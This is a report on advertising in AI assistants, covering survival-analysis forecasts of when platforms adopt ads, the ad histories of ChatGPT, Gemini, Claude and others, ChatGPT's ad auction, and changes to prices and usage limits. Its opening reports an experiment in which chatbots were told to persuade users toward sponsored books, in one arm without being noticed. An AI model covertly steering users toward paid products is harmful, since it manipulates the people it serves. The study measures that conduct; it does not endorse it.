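*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that measured what people chose. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a large catalogue, in which a random fifth of the books had been marked as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. In the table, "Noticed the right books" is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were, averaged across people. Anyone who saw no bias counts as zero.

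| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed the right books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

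By chance, 20% of people would choose sponsored books, so the search page had little effect, while the persuasive chatbot roughly tripled the share. The warning and labels made little difference to what people chose, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its purpose made its persuasion weaker but much harder to detect. The five models did not differ significantly.

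People who had used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who had searched, but no more confident that the book they chose suited them. The researchers then offered everyone $1 in place of the book, and about a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Most people stuck with their decision after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, but the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a persuasive chatbot and by about 1 point among those who had searched.

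These figures probably overstate how easily a chatbot could steer people spending their own money, because the books were free. But they may understate the harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were as good as the others on average, whereas real advertisers gain most by promoting things people wouldn't otherwise pick. Neither experiment followed people for months, so it is unknown whether those who discover this kind of advertising would use a chatbot less.

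ChatGPT's ads work differently, according to OpenAI, which says they do not influence the answers. If that is true, the closest match in the book experiment is the chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. That chatbot did not sell significantly more sponsored books than the search page did.

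## Turning the histories into probabilities

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a last resort for the company (Olson, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*). Anyone who forecast from that remark would have thought ads in ChatGPT unlikely, but they arrived within about two years. A forecaster could instead ask how often similar services introduced ads, whatever their founders had said.

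The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people forecast badly because they study the case at hand and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman later called studying the case itself the inside view, and looking at similar cases the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's favourite example. He belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, which guessed it would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished in eight years.

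Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past cases that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the spread of their outcomes, and places the new case within it. Flyvbjerg and a consultancy did this for the British government with 172 finished road projects, 80% of which had overrun their budgets by 32% or less. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget on a £100 million road should therefore set aside £132 million.

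According to Flyvbjerg, the method helps most with ventures that are new to their planners, because optimism and the wish to win approval distort those forecasts most. Statements about advertising have the same two problems, since a founder may sincerely underestimate how much money the service will need and also has a reason to reassure users. The method does worse when the outcome is unprecedented, or when a technology is so new that comparable cases are hard to find. It is also harder to apply to platforms because the class of free services with over 100 million users is about a tenth the size of Flyvbjerg's class of roads.

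### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Cancer researchers have censored cases whenever patients are still well when a study closes, and Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual solution, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates S(t), the share of cases in which the event has not happened by time t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every event time up to t

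Here d is the number of events at that time and n is the number of cases still at risk just before it. A censored case counts in n until the last date it was known to be free of the event. It adds no fraction of its own to the product, but by increasing n it brings the earlier fractions closer to 1.

The table below applies this to the fourteen services with known launch and first-ad dates, plus Wikipedia, Vine and Google+, which never carried ads.

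| Years since launch | What happened | Services at risk just before | Multiply by | Share still without ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.8 | First ads on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Google, Threads and Twitter, in that order | 17, falling to 12 | 16/17 × 15/16 × … × 11/12 | 64.7% |
| 3.1 | First ads on Instagram and Snapchat | 11 | 9/11 | 52.9% |
| 3.6 | First ads on Pinterest | 9 | 8/9 | 47.1% |
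| 4.0 | First ads on Reddit | 8 | 7/8 | 41.2% |
| 4.0 | Vine closes | 7 | – | 41.2% |
| 5.0 | First ads on LinkedIn | 6 | 5/6 | 34.3% |
| 7.8 | Google+ closes | 5 | – | 34.3% |
| 8.2 | First ads on Telegram | 4 | 3/4 | 25.7% |
| 8.9 | First ads on Discord | 3 | 2/3 | 17.2% |
| 16 | First ads on WhatsApp | 2 | 1/2 | 8.6% |
| 25.9 | Wikipedia still has no ads | 1 | – | 8.6% |

Reddit and Vine are tied at four years. By convention, events are counted before departures, so Vine is still at risk when Reddit's ads arrive. Six services remain after Vine leaves, so LinkedIn's ads cut the share by a sixth instead of a seventh.

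The share of services without ads falls below half at 3.6 years, the Kaplan–Meier median. The raw median for the fourteen services that did show ads is 3.1 years. The two are close because half the class had ads before any service dropped out. The gap is wider at eight years, when the Kaplan–Meier share without ads is 34%, but only three of the fourteen (21%) had yet to show ads.

### The chance of ads in the next 12 months

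Suppose a service has just passed its third birthday without ads. The chance that they arrive in the next year is the share of waiting services that stop waiting during it:

1 − S(4)/S(3) = 1 − 0.412/0.647 = 36%

Eleven services still had no ads after three years, and four of them (36%) had ads by four years: Instagram, Snapchat, Pinterest and Reddit. Leaving out the censored cases, Wikipedia, Vine and Google+, would raise that share to four out of eight, or 50%. This would distort the forecast much more than it would the median, because those three services were over a quarter of the eleven.

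The 36% is probably too high for another reason. No service got its first ads in its third year, four did in their fourth, and one of the remaining six did in its fifth. There is no obvious reason for the fourth year to stand out. Pinterest, Instagram and Snapchat all started showing ads between October 2013 and October 2014, perhaps because advertisers were then learning to buy space in phone apps. If so, the timing in those three cases depended more on the advertising market than on the services' ages.

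Spreading the events over more years reduces the effect of this cluster. Between their second and fifth birthdays, the eleven services spent a total of 25.8 years without ads, and five of them got ads in that period. The hazard is therefore 5/25.8, or 0.19 a year, which gives an 18% chance over 12 months (1 − e^−0.19). The hazard was about the same in the first two years, with six first ads in 28.8 service-years. After five years it fell to 0.07 a year, with three first ads in 41.8 service-years.

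This later fall occurs because the services most likely to advertise leave the group early, and those that remain are mostly messaging apps and an encyclopedia run by a charity. It doesn't mean that a service becomes less likely to introduce ads as it ages.

About 25% is a fair compromise between 18% and 36%, and seventeen services are too few to give a more exact figure. ChatGPT's ads arrived early in its fourth year, but one case isn't enough to tell whether 25% was too low.

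### How uncertain the estimates are

Greenwood's formula gives the standard error at any point on the curve as S(t) times the square root of the sum of d/(n(n − d)) over the events up to time t. At four years the standard error is 0.412 × √0.084, or 0.119, so the 95% interval for the share still without ads is 18% to 65%. By the same method, the interval for the median wait is 1.6 to 8.2 years.

Even these intervals are too narrow. *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* notes that Greenwood's formula understates the uncertainty in small samples. Each interval also applies to only one date. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* describes a simulation with 200 subjects in which 95% limits of this kind enclosed the whole true curve over the range tested only 38.8% of the time. A forecaster who reads several dates off one curve will probably be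 wrong about at least one of them.

The 12-month forecast is based on four out of eleven cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 65%. The data rule out ads being almost certain or almost impossible in the fourth year, but little else.

Classes smaller than this can give absurd answers. WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord each went three years without ads and added none in the fourth. The observed rate is 0 out of 3, but that doesn't mean a messaging app can't start advertising in its fourth year. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of events among n cases. This is the same as adding one imaginary case with the event and one without it. For the messaging apps it gives 1/5, or 20%. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* gives a formula for the exact 95% interval, which for 0 out of 3 runs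 from zero to 71%.

For the main class, Laplace's rule gives 5/13, or 38%, close to the observed 36%. When there are few real cases, though, the rule's two imaginary cases strongly affect the estimate, and they imply a starting chance of 50%, which is high for one particular year. A forecaster who starts from 20% could instead add one imaginary case with ads and four without, which lowers the estimate for messaging apps to 1/8, or 13%. If the rule and the raw share differ widely, the class is too small to rely on.

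### Biases and their direction

**Counting only large services makes the median wait for ads look too long.** The class contains only services that passed 100 million users, so it leaves out those that started showing ads while small and then faded. If ten of those had started within two years of launch, adding them would bring the median below two years. The chance of ads in the fourth year would still be four out of eleven, because all ten would already have had ads by the end of year three. This bias therefore affects the 12-month forecast much less than the median.

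Adding successful platforms missing from the sample can also change the figures. Gmail had ads from the start, so adding it wouldn't change the fourth-year figure. WeChat's first ads came after about four years, and counting them in the fourth year would raise that figure to five out of twelve, or 42%.

**Closures make ads look more likely than they are.** A service that shuts down can't start advertising later, unlike one still running when the list ends. Statisticians call the closure a competing risk. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) explain in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* that the Kaplan–Meier method treats both cases alike and so overstates the chance of the event.

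For each time a service gets its first ads, their correction finds the chance that a service is still running without ads just before then. It multiplies that chance by the share of the remaining services that get ads at that point, then adds up the results. Just before LinkedIn got ads, six of the original seventeen services were running without them. One of the six then got ads, which adds 6/17 × 1/6, or 1/17. By 16 years the total is 14/17, or 82%, compared with 91% from the Kaplan–Meier curve.

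*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the higher kind of figure as the probability in an ideal world where the other events don't exist. That figure may be better for a service with a billion users, which is unlikely to close soon, but it would be badly wrong for an ordinary start-up. The 100-million-user rule also leaves out most closures. If five more services had reached three years without ads and closed during the fourth, the chance of ads in that year would drop from 36% to 25% (four out of sixteen).

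**Shared owners make the estimate look more certain than it is.** Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads, and it made at least three of the four decisions to start advertising after it already had an advertising business, so the four are not independent evidence. A rough correction is to count each as a quarter of a service, which reduces the sample from seventeen to fourteen. The median then rises from 3.6 to 4.0 years, and the fourth-year chance falls from 36% to 34%.

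The small change in the estimate is partly luck, since adjusting for ownership could have moved it up or down. The adjustment more reliably widens the interval. Giving less weight to Meta also doesn't account for influences that companies share, such as the state of the advertising market in 2013 and 2014.

**Vague dates mostly make waits look too long.** The dates for Reddit and LinkedIn are upper limits. Clark and colleagues call this left censoring, which means we know only that the event had happened by a certain time. The uncertainty falls around the third and fourth birthdays, where it matters most. If Reddit's first ads came a few months after its fourth birthday, the fourth-year figure drops to three out of eleven, or 27%. If Reddit's and LinkedIn's first ads both came during the fourth year, it rises to five out of eleven, or 45%. If both came before the third birthday, it falls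 to three out of nine, or 33%.

Launch dates are less of a problem. Axios' *A timeline of Snap's advertising, from launch to IPO* (2017) puts Snapchat's launch in July 2011, two months earlier than the date used here. Using the earlier date lengthens Snapchat's wait from 3.1 to 3.3 years but does not change the fourth-year figure.

**Definitions chosen after the fact can push the answer either way**, usually towards what the forecaster already believes. Suppose we count from the date a service opened to advertisers generally, instead of the first ad anyone saw. Fifteen of the seventeen services hadn't reached that point at three years, and four of those fifteen (YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Reddit) reached it in the next 12 months, a rate of 27%. Either definition is reasonable, but a forecaster who tries both and reports the one that fits a new case better is choosing the definition based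 on the answer it gives.

Grouping WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord as messaging apps has this flaw too. The remedy is to choose the event, the class and the start date before collecting the outcomes. Clark and colleagues also advise choosing an event that can't be misclassified. For this reason, cancer researchers often count deaths from any cause instead of deciding which ones the cancer caused. For platforms, the closest equivalent is the first ad that any ordinary user sees.

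### How the class changes the answer

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice of a reference class as part art and part science. The table shows how much the probabilities depend on that choice. Each row starts with the services that had gone three years without the event.

| Class | Event | Waiting at three years | Event in the next 12 months | Share | Rule of succession |
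|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All free platforms | First ad | 11 | 4 | 36% | 38% |
| Free platforms launched since 2010 | First ad | 7 | 3 | 43% | 44% |
| Free platforms with a larger parent company | First ad | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Subscription services | First plan with ads | 5 | 1 | 20% | 29% |
| Subscription services | First price rise | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

Platforms launched since 2010 look slightly quicker to introduce ads than older ones, but only because of the cluster in 2013 and 2014. Of the platforms still without ads after three years, three of the seven newer ones got them in the fourth year, compared with one of the four older ones (Reddit). That difference could easily be chance.

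The class with a parent company contains Instagram, Google+, Vine and Reddit, which the magazine publisher Condé Nast bought in 2006. WhatsApp doesn't belong in it, because Facebook bought WhatsApp about five years after launch and the founders were still in charge at three years. Vine may not belong either, since its parent, Twitter, was losing money. TikTok and Threads had rich parents but got ads within two years, so they had left the group by the three-year mark. This is a reason not to apply the overall speed of a class to a service that has already waited, because the class may look quick only because of its quickest members, and that service isn't one of them.

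Of the five subscription services that had no advertising plan at three years (Netflix, Amazon Prime's video service, YouTube Premium, Disney+ and Apple Music), only Disney+ introduced one in its fourth year. These services may have waited longer than the free platforms because they had income from monthly fees. A service with a large free version and a paid plan belongs partly to both classes. No calculation can determine how much weight each class should get, so a forecaster can only state the weights used. Equal weights on the free platforms' 36% and the subscription services' 20% would give 28%.

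The price-rise row measures something different and is less reliable. All seven subscription services in that class have raised their prices, so the row has no censored cases. Including a service that had held its price for a decade would lower the 50%. Peacock first raised its price almost exactly at three years, and counting it among the services that had not yet done so would change the 50% to three out of five.

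A forecaster starts with the rate for the class, then adjusts it for facts about the particular service. Flyvbjerg would let planners use a smaller allowance for overruns only if they had evidence that they were better at estimating costs than their predecessors. By the same standard, a forecaster could raise the 25% for a service whose growth had stalled or whose costs per user were high, since both should lead it to charge sooner. We can't tell from the histories how far to raise it, because no one has measured those conditions across all seventeen services.

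### Why degradation has no single base rate

A platform's first ad is public and usually leaves a record, and people who disagree about its date seldom differ by more than a year or two. Degradation has no such date, so a forecaster must choose what to measure and how large a loss counts, then work out what would have happened without the change.

Whether a platform counts as degraded can depend entirely on the threshold. In Pandora's experiment, people on the heaviest ad schedule listened 4.5% less than people on the lightest. In the Android app store, going from one ad to six cut daily use by 2.2%. Facebook users who see no ads spend 7% more time there, so ads cut use by about 6.5%. If a 1% loss of use counts as degradation, all three cases qualify. With a 5% threshold only Facebook does, and with a 10% threshold none do.

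The ranking of platforms by size of loss also depends on the measure. The app store lost 5% of installs, more than twice its loss of daily use. Facebook had the largest loss of time spent, but the drop in the amount people would accept to give it up was too small to distinguish from chance.

The date also depends on these choices. With a threshold of 1%, an extra ad an hour counted as degrading Pandora only some months after listeners first heard it, so a study that stopped after a month would have recorded no event.

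Most monetisation events have no published experiment. These cases are missing rather than censored, because the loss may already have happened without anyone outside the company knowing. Companies have more reason to publish a small loss than a large one, so a base rate of degradation drawn from published experiments would probably be too low. Forecasters can predict a specific outcome, such as whether a company's own holdout group will show a loss of at least 2% in time spent after a year, but only for companies that run the test and release the result.

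## What AI assistants have done so far

ChatGPT turned four in November 2026 and most of its rivals are younger, but their owners have already introduced ads, more expensive plans and tighter limits. Outsiders can date most of these changes, but hardly anyone has measured what users lost as a result.

### First advertisements

The waits in the table are counted the same way as for the older platforms. For assistants without ads, the count stops at 5 December 2026.

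| Assistant | Opened | First ad | Wait (years) | Latest position on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Feb 2023, as Bing Chat | Mar 2023 | 0.1 | Carries ads |
| Google AI Overviews | May 2024 | Oct 2024 | 0.4 | Carries ads |
| Google AI Mode | Mar 2025 | 2025 | Under 1 | Carries ads |
| Perplexity | Dec 2022 | Nov 2024 | 1.9 | Withdrew them by Feb 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Nov 2022 | Feb 2026 | 3.2 | Free and Go plans only |
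| Google's Gemini app | Mar 2023, as Bard | None | 3.7 so far | Google is hiring for ads in the app |
| Claude | Jul 2023 | None | 3.4 so far | Anthropic says it has no plan to sell them |
| Meta AI | Sep 2023 | None in chats | 3.2 so far | Chats help choose ads on Meta's other apps |
| Grok | Nov 2023 | No clear date | – | Plan announced Aug 2025 |

Microsoft and Google added ads fastest where the assistant was part of a search engine. Google put ads into AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of its results, within five months of their American launch. It began testing ads in AI Mode the following year, and in October 2026 it extended its ads in AI search to follow-up questions. These products drew on the search engines' existing advertisers, so they are a poor guide to how long it will be before stand-alone assistants carry ads.

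Google has been much slower to put ads in the Gemini app, its direct rival to ChatGPT. In January 2026, two days before OpenAI announced its own ads, Google said it had no current plans for ads in Gemini (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has since advertised a job working on ads for the app, but that doesn't count as a first ad. Google took months to put ads in AI Overviews but has gone almost four years without them in Gemini, which suggests that the kind of product matters at least as much as whether the parent company sells ads.

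Perplexity, an AI search engine, is the only company in the table that started showing ads and then stopped. It began with sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025 and had dropped ads by February 2026. Its executives said ads would make people doubt the answers. The ads had also reportedly earned only about $20,000 in the last quarter of 2024, so dropping them cost Perplexity far less than it would cost OpenAI.

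Meta made a change that fits none of the five kinds of event. Since 16 December 2025 it has used what people discuss with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. The chat itself shows no ads, and the number of ads elsewhere need not rise. But people who use the assistant now give Meta more information and have no setting to stop it. They may even benefit if the ads suit them better, given how much poorly matched ads reduced time on Facebook in the browser-extension experiment.

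Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear among the suggestions in Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X. There is no clear date when ordinary users first saw such ads, so this report records only the announcement.

### How OpenAI came round to ads

In 2024 Sam Altman described ads as a last resort, one of several statements that OpenAI later moved away from. Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025) traces the change. Altman told a Harvard audience in May 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling". That December Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said OpenAI had no active plans to pursue advertising. Four months later, leaked internal documents forecast $1 billion in 2026 and $25 billion in 2029 from "free user monetization". By the summer of 2025 Altman said he was "not totally against" ads, and in September the company was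 looking for someone to run its efforts to make money from ChatGPT, including ads.

The internal forecasts were a better guide than OpenAI executives' public statements. Friar's statement was probably true when she made it, but ads arrived 14 months later. Google's statement that it has "no current plans" for ads in Gemini is similar and deserves about the same weight.

Money is the obvious reason for the change. OpenAI took in $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and had an operating loss of $7.8 billion. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* links the reversal to a $14 billion loss that internal documents projected for 2026. This fits the prediction that companies start charging sooner when each use costs them a lot, though OpenAI also spends heavily on research, which doesn't depend on how many people use the free version.

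Competition may have slightly delayed ads in ChatGPT. On 2 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" that paused the advertising work, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. OpenAI had been losing ground to Google's newest Gemini model, and Altman wanted staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the ads about six weeks later, on 16 January 2026, and began testing them on 9 February.

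### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic has given the firmest pledge against ads. It said in February 2026 that its assistant Claude would stay ad-free, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no answers shaped by advertisers. It also bought Super Bowl commercials that showed chatbots slipping sales pitches into their answers. The Next Web (2026) describes the commercials as an implicit contrast with OpenAI's decision to run ads. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them dishonest because OpenAI had said it would never put sales pitches in answers.

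Anthropic said in its October 2026 filing for a share listing that it had no plan to sell ads. That wording is weaker than its February statement, though the earlier statement also allowed for a change, since Anthropic promised to explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered. However, investors can sue over a misleading filing, so a company has more reason to be careful in one than in a blog post.

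Anthropic also gives up less revenue by refusing ads than OpenAI would, because most of its revenue comes from businesses and it has far fewer free users to show ads to. But it needs money too. The Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported that a draft of the filing showed a loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI's ads appear below an answer and include the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system picks an ad.

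If someone asks ChatGPT for help planning a week's walking in Wales, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses these to find ads with similar meanings. A language model trained for the job then reads the conversation and selects some of those ads. Further checks remove ads that break the rules, are off the subject, or come from advertisers who have used up their daily budget. An auction decides which ad appears and what it costs. If the result arrives too late, ChatGPT shows the answer without an ad.

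Advertisers can buy keywords on Google, but on ChatGPT they write "context hints" describing the conversations where their product would be useful. The hints don't guarantee a place in any of those conversations, according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. The guide suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click and describes the auction as "relevance-weighted, second-price".

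The system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. As in Google's auctions, the winner usually pays just enough to stay ahead. Suppose a tent maker bids $3 and scores 0.8, while a travel insurer bids $5 and scores 0.4. The tent maker wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50, since 2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0. This is good for the user, who sees the more relevant ad even though the insurer bid more.

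But OpenAI could use the scores to raise prices, as Google did, and the guide doesn't show how OpenAI sets them. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and it would probably lose advertisers if it tried now, because they have many other places to buy ads.

### Who sees the ads, and what OpenAI promised

ChatGPT shows ads to people on the free version and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. The Plus, Pro, business and education plans have none. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the company shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, in temporary chats, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. The first test covered only logged-in users. By May, American advertisers could also reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

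OpenAI published five principles when it announced the ads: advertising serves its mission of wide access to AI, ads don't influence answers, conversations stay private from advertisers, users keep control, and trust comes before revenue. The first and last are too general to test, but the other three could be checked.

OpenAI's ad system uses separate models and code from the system that writes replies, so an advertiser's bid can't directly affect the answer. The chat model can't see the ad unless the user chooses to share it. This separation is a stronger safeguard than a promise alone, though the description of it is OpenAI's own. It also doesn't rule out slower effects. If ads earn the most beneath conversations about shopping, OpenAI has a reason to build an assistant that brings up shopping more often. Google's founders once had a similar worry, that a search engine could profit from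 poor results.

**Privacy.** Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI can use a person's past chats and saved memories to choose ads if personalisation is on. If it is off, ads are based on the current conversation. OpenAI did not at first offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) describes the arrangement as leasing people's data in aggregate rather than selling it. In February OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By August it was offering advertisers "custom audiences", a tool that on other platforms lets a business aim ads at a list of people it already knows. Whether that breaks the promise depends on how small a list OpenAI accepts.

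OpenAI says it will always offer a way to avoid ads, "including a paid tier that's ad-free", but doesn't specify which tier. It has separately said that Plus will not have ads, but this commitment alone would allow them in Plus as long as Pro stayed ad-free.

Free ChatGPT users who opt out of ads get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation and deep research, which writes long reports from web sources. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Go subscribers could make the same trade, but according to OpenAI's help page, only free users can now do so. To avoid ads, someone paying $8 a month for Go must therefore switch to the free plan and opt out there, or upgrade to Plus, which cost $20 a month when the ads were announced.

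### More ads in more places

At launch, OpenAI charged advertisers $60 per thousand ad views and required them to commit at least $200,000. In May it opened a self-service tool to American businesses (Axios, *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*, 2026) and let them pay by the click. The tool quickly brought in small advertisers.

| Date in 2026 | Where ads ran | Advertisers | Annualised revenue |
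|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | United States | A small invited group | – |
| 26 March | United States | Over 600 | Over $100 million |
| 11 August | Now also Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea | – | – |
| 31 August | Over 40 countries | Tens of thousands | $1 billion |
| 23 September | Over 60 countries | – | – |
| 21 October | 89 countries | Over 100,000 since launch | – |

The March figures come from a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*, and the August total comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

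Annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, so $1 billion means about $83 million a month. OpenAI had earned much less than $1 billion from ads by the end of August. If the annualised rate rose smoothly from $100 million to $1 billion over the five months from late March, sales in that period came to only about $170 million. To meet the leaked forecast of $1 billion for all of 2026, annualised ad revenue would have to average nearly $2.5 billion from September to December.

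ChatGPT had over 1 billion weekly users in August, so the ads were earning about $1 a year from each. Meta's latest quarterly revenue works out at about $71 a year for each person who uses its apps on a given day. This comparison overstates the gap, because daily users are more active than weekly ones, and many ChatGPT users were on ad-free plans or in countries without ads. Even so, OpenAI's ads have so far earned only a small fraction of what an established ad business earns per user.

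It is uncertain how many countries had ChatGPT ads in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives 89, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, up from 63 in September. OpenAI's total is probably right, since 63 plus 26 is 89. The Information also reports that 100,000 advertisers "now use" the platform, up from 20,000 in late August, but OpenAI counts everyone who has ever run a campaign, including any who have since stopped.

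Showing ads in new countries doesn't raise the ad load for people who already saw them, but adding ads to new parts of the product does. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (5 October 2026) introduced a visual format that shows several pictures from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates an image and disappears when the image is ready. A test began in the United States that month. This is the first clear increase in ChatGPT's ad load, about eight months after the first ad. Google and Facebook took years to reach their most disputed steps, and Prime Video took about a year and a half to double its ads.

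The new ads may not bother people much, since they appear during a wait that users would have had anyway. OpenAI still shows only one ad unit at a time. It hasn't published the share of answers that include ads, so outsiders can't calculate the ad load.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes another test, in which some people who click an ad have, since September, been able to talk to a "Sponsored Agent", a chatbot paid for by the business. Because they clicked an ad, they should know that a seller is behind the conversation. But in the book experiment, a warning did little to make the chatbot less persuasive.

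OpenAI has released some evidence that the ads work for advertisers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer it traced to ChatGPT than for each one from its paid search ads, though tracing a sale to an ad doesn't show that the ad caused it. The evidence from Dose, a wellness brand, is stronger because its ads produced a statistically significant rise in sales, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. OpenAI picked these examples, and neither shows whether users were better off.

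### A share of sales

Assistants have barely started to take a cut of purchases. In September 2025 OpenAI let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT and charged the seller a small fee on each sale. It scaled the feature back in March 2026 in favour of sending buyers to the shops' own checkouts. So little money passed through the assistant that OpenAI had no meaningful fee to raise. Ads have so far been a much easier way for OpenAI to charge businesses.

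### Subscription prices

The companies settled on about $20 a month for their first paid plans and then added much dearer ones.

| Company | First paid assistant plan | First dearer plan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Plus, $20 (Feb 2023) | Pro, $200 (Dec 2024) |
| Anthropic | Pro, $20 (Sep 2023) | Max, $100 or $200 (Apr 2025) |
| Google | Gemini Advanced, $19.99 (Feb 2024) | AI Ultra, $249.99 (May 2025) |
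| Perplexity | Pro, $20 (2023) | Max, $200 (Jul 2025) |

By January 2026, almost three years after ChatGPT Plus launched, none of the four had raised the price of its original plan. Inflation had reduced the value of $20 by about 8% since the launch. OpenAI and Google had also added cheaper plans, with Go at $8 and Google's AI Plus at $7.99.

The clear price rises came when companies added an assistant to a product people already paid for. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal version of Microsoft 365, its Office subscription, and raised the American price by 43%, from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. Subscribers could keep the old price on a "Classic" plan without Copilot. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft showed people this plan only once they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. The new price may have been a bargain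 for subscribers who wanted Copilot, which had cost $20 a month on its own, but those who didn't want it paid $36 more a year unless they switched to Classic.

X raised the price of Premium+, its top plan, from $16 to $22 in December 2024 and to about $40 two months later, when it released a new version of its chatbot, Grok. The price rose about 150% in total, though X also removed the plan's last ads and let subscribers use Grok more.

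Go is a different case, because OpenAI added ads to a plan people already paid for. Go launched in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month with no ads. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reported that ads were coming a year later, with the price still at 399 rupees. Indian subscribers therefore went through much the same change as American Prime Video subscribers, though any increase in Go's allowances over that year would offset some of the loss. American Go subscribers had less reason to complain, because OpenAI told them about the ads the day Go went on sale in the US.

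### Limits and cheaper models

A company can also charge more by giving less for the same price. If $20 buys 400 long answers a month and the limit falls to 300, each answer costs a third more, though the listed price stays the same. AI assistants are especially prone to this because the company pays for the computing power behind every answer and the limits often change with demand.

Within days of releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI cut the message limit for Plus subscribers from 100 every four hours to 25 every three hours, a fall of two-thirds in the hourly rate. It doubled the limit to 50 in July and allowed 80 every three hours with its next main model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Scarce computing power explains the early cut better than a wish to give subscribers less for their money, since OpenAI reversed it as capacity grew.

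GPT-5's release in August 2025 caused more anger. OpenAI removed its older models overnight and gave Plus subscribers 200 messages a week with the version that reasons at length before answering. Users complained of lost features and a colder manner. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users and raised the weekly limit to 3,000, so subscribers can get a company to reverse changes when the loss is sudden and obvious. Free users got ten GPT-5 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model.

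GPT-5 also came with a router, software that decides which model should answer each question. Many users suspected that it was there to save money, but at first it raised the cost of serving free users. Altman reported that the share of them using a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, because the router chose such models for people who had never picked one themselves. In December 2025 OpenAI turned off automatic routing for free and Go users, who then got a fast model unless they chose the reasoning model, which most had never done before the router was introduced. This change probably reduced the quality of answers to difficult questions for more people than a tighter message limit would have.

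Anthropic has faced a court case over its usage limits. Max subscribers pay $100 for "5x" or $200 for "20x" the use that the $20 Pro plan allows. In August 2025, after some people had left its coding tool running day and night, Anthropic added weekly limits to the existing ones, which reset every five hours. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Anthropic estimated that a typical Pro subscriber could use its mid-range model for 40 to 80 hours a week, a 5x subscriber for 140 to 280 hours, and a 20x subscriber for 240 to 480. The 20x plan therefore gave about six times as much weekly use of that model as Pro for ten times the price, but it also included the strongest model and allowed far more use in each five-hour session.

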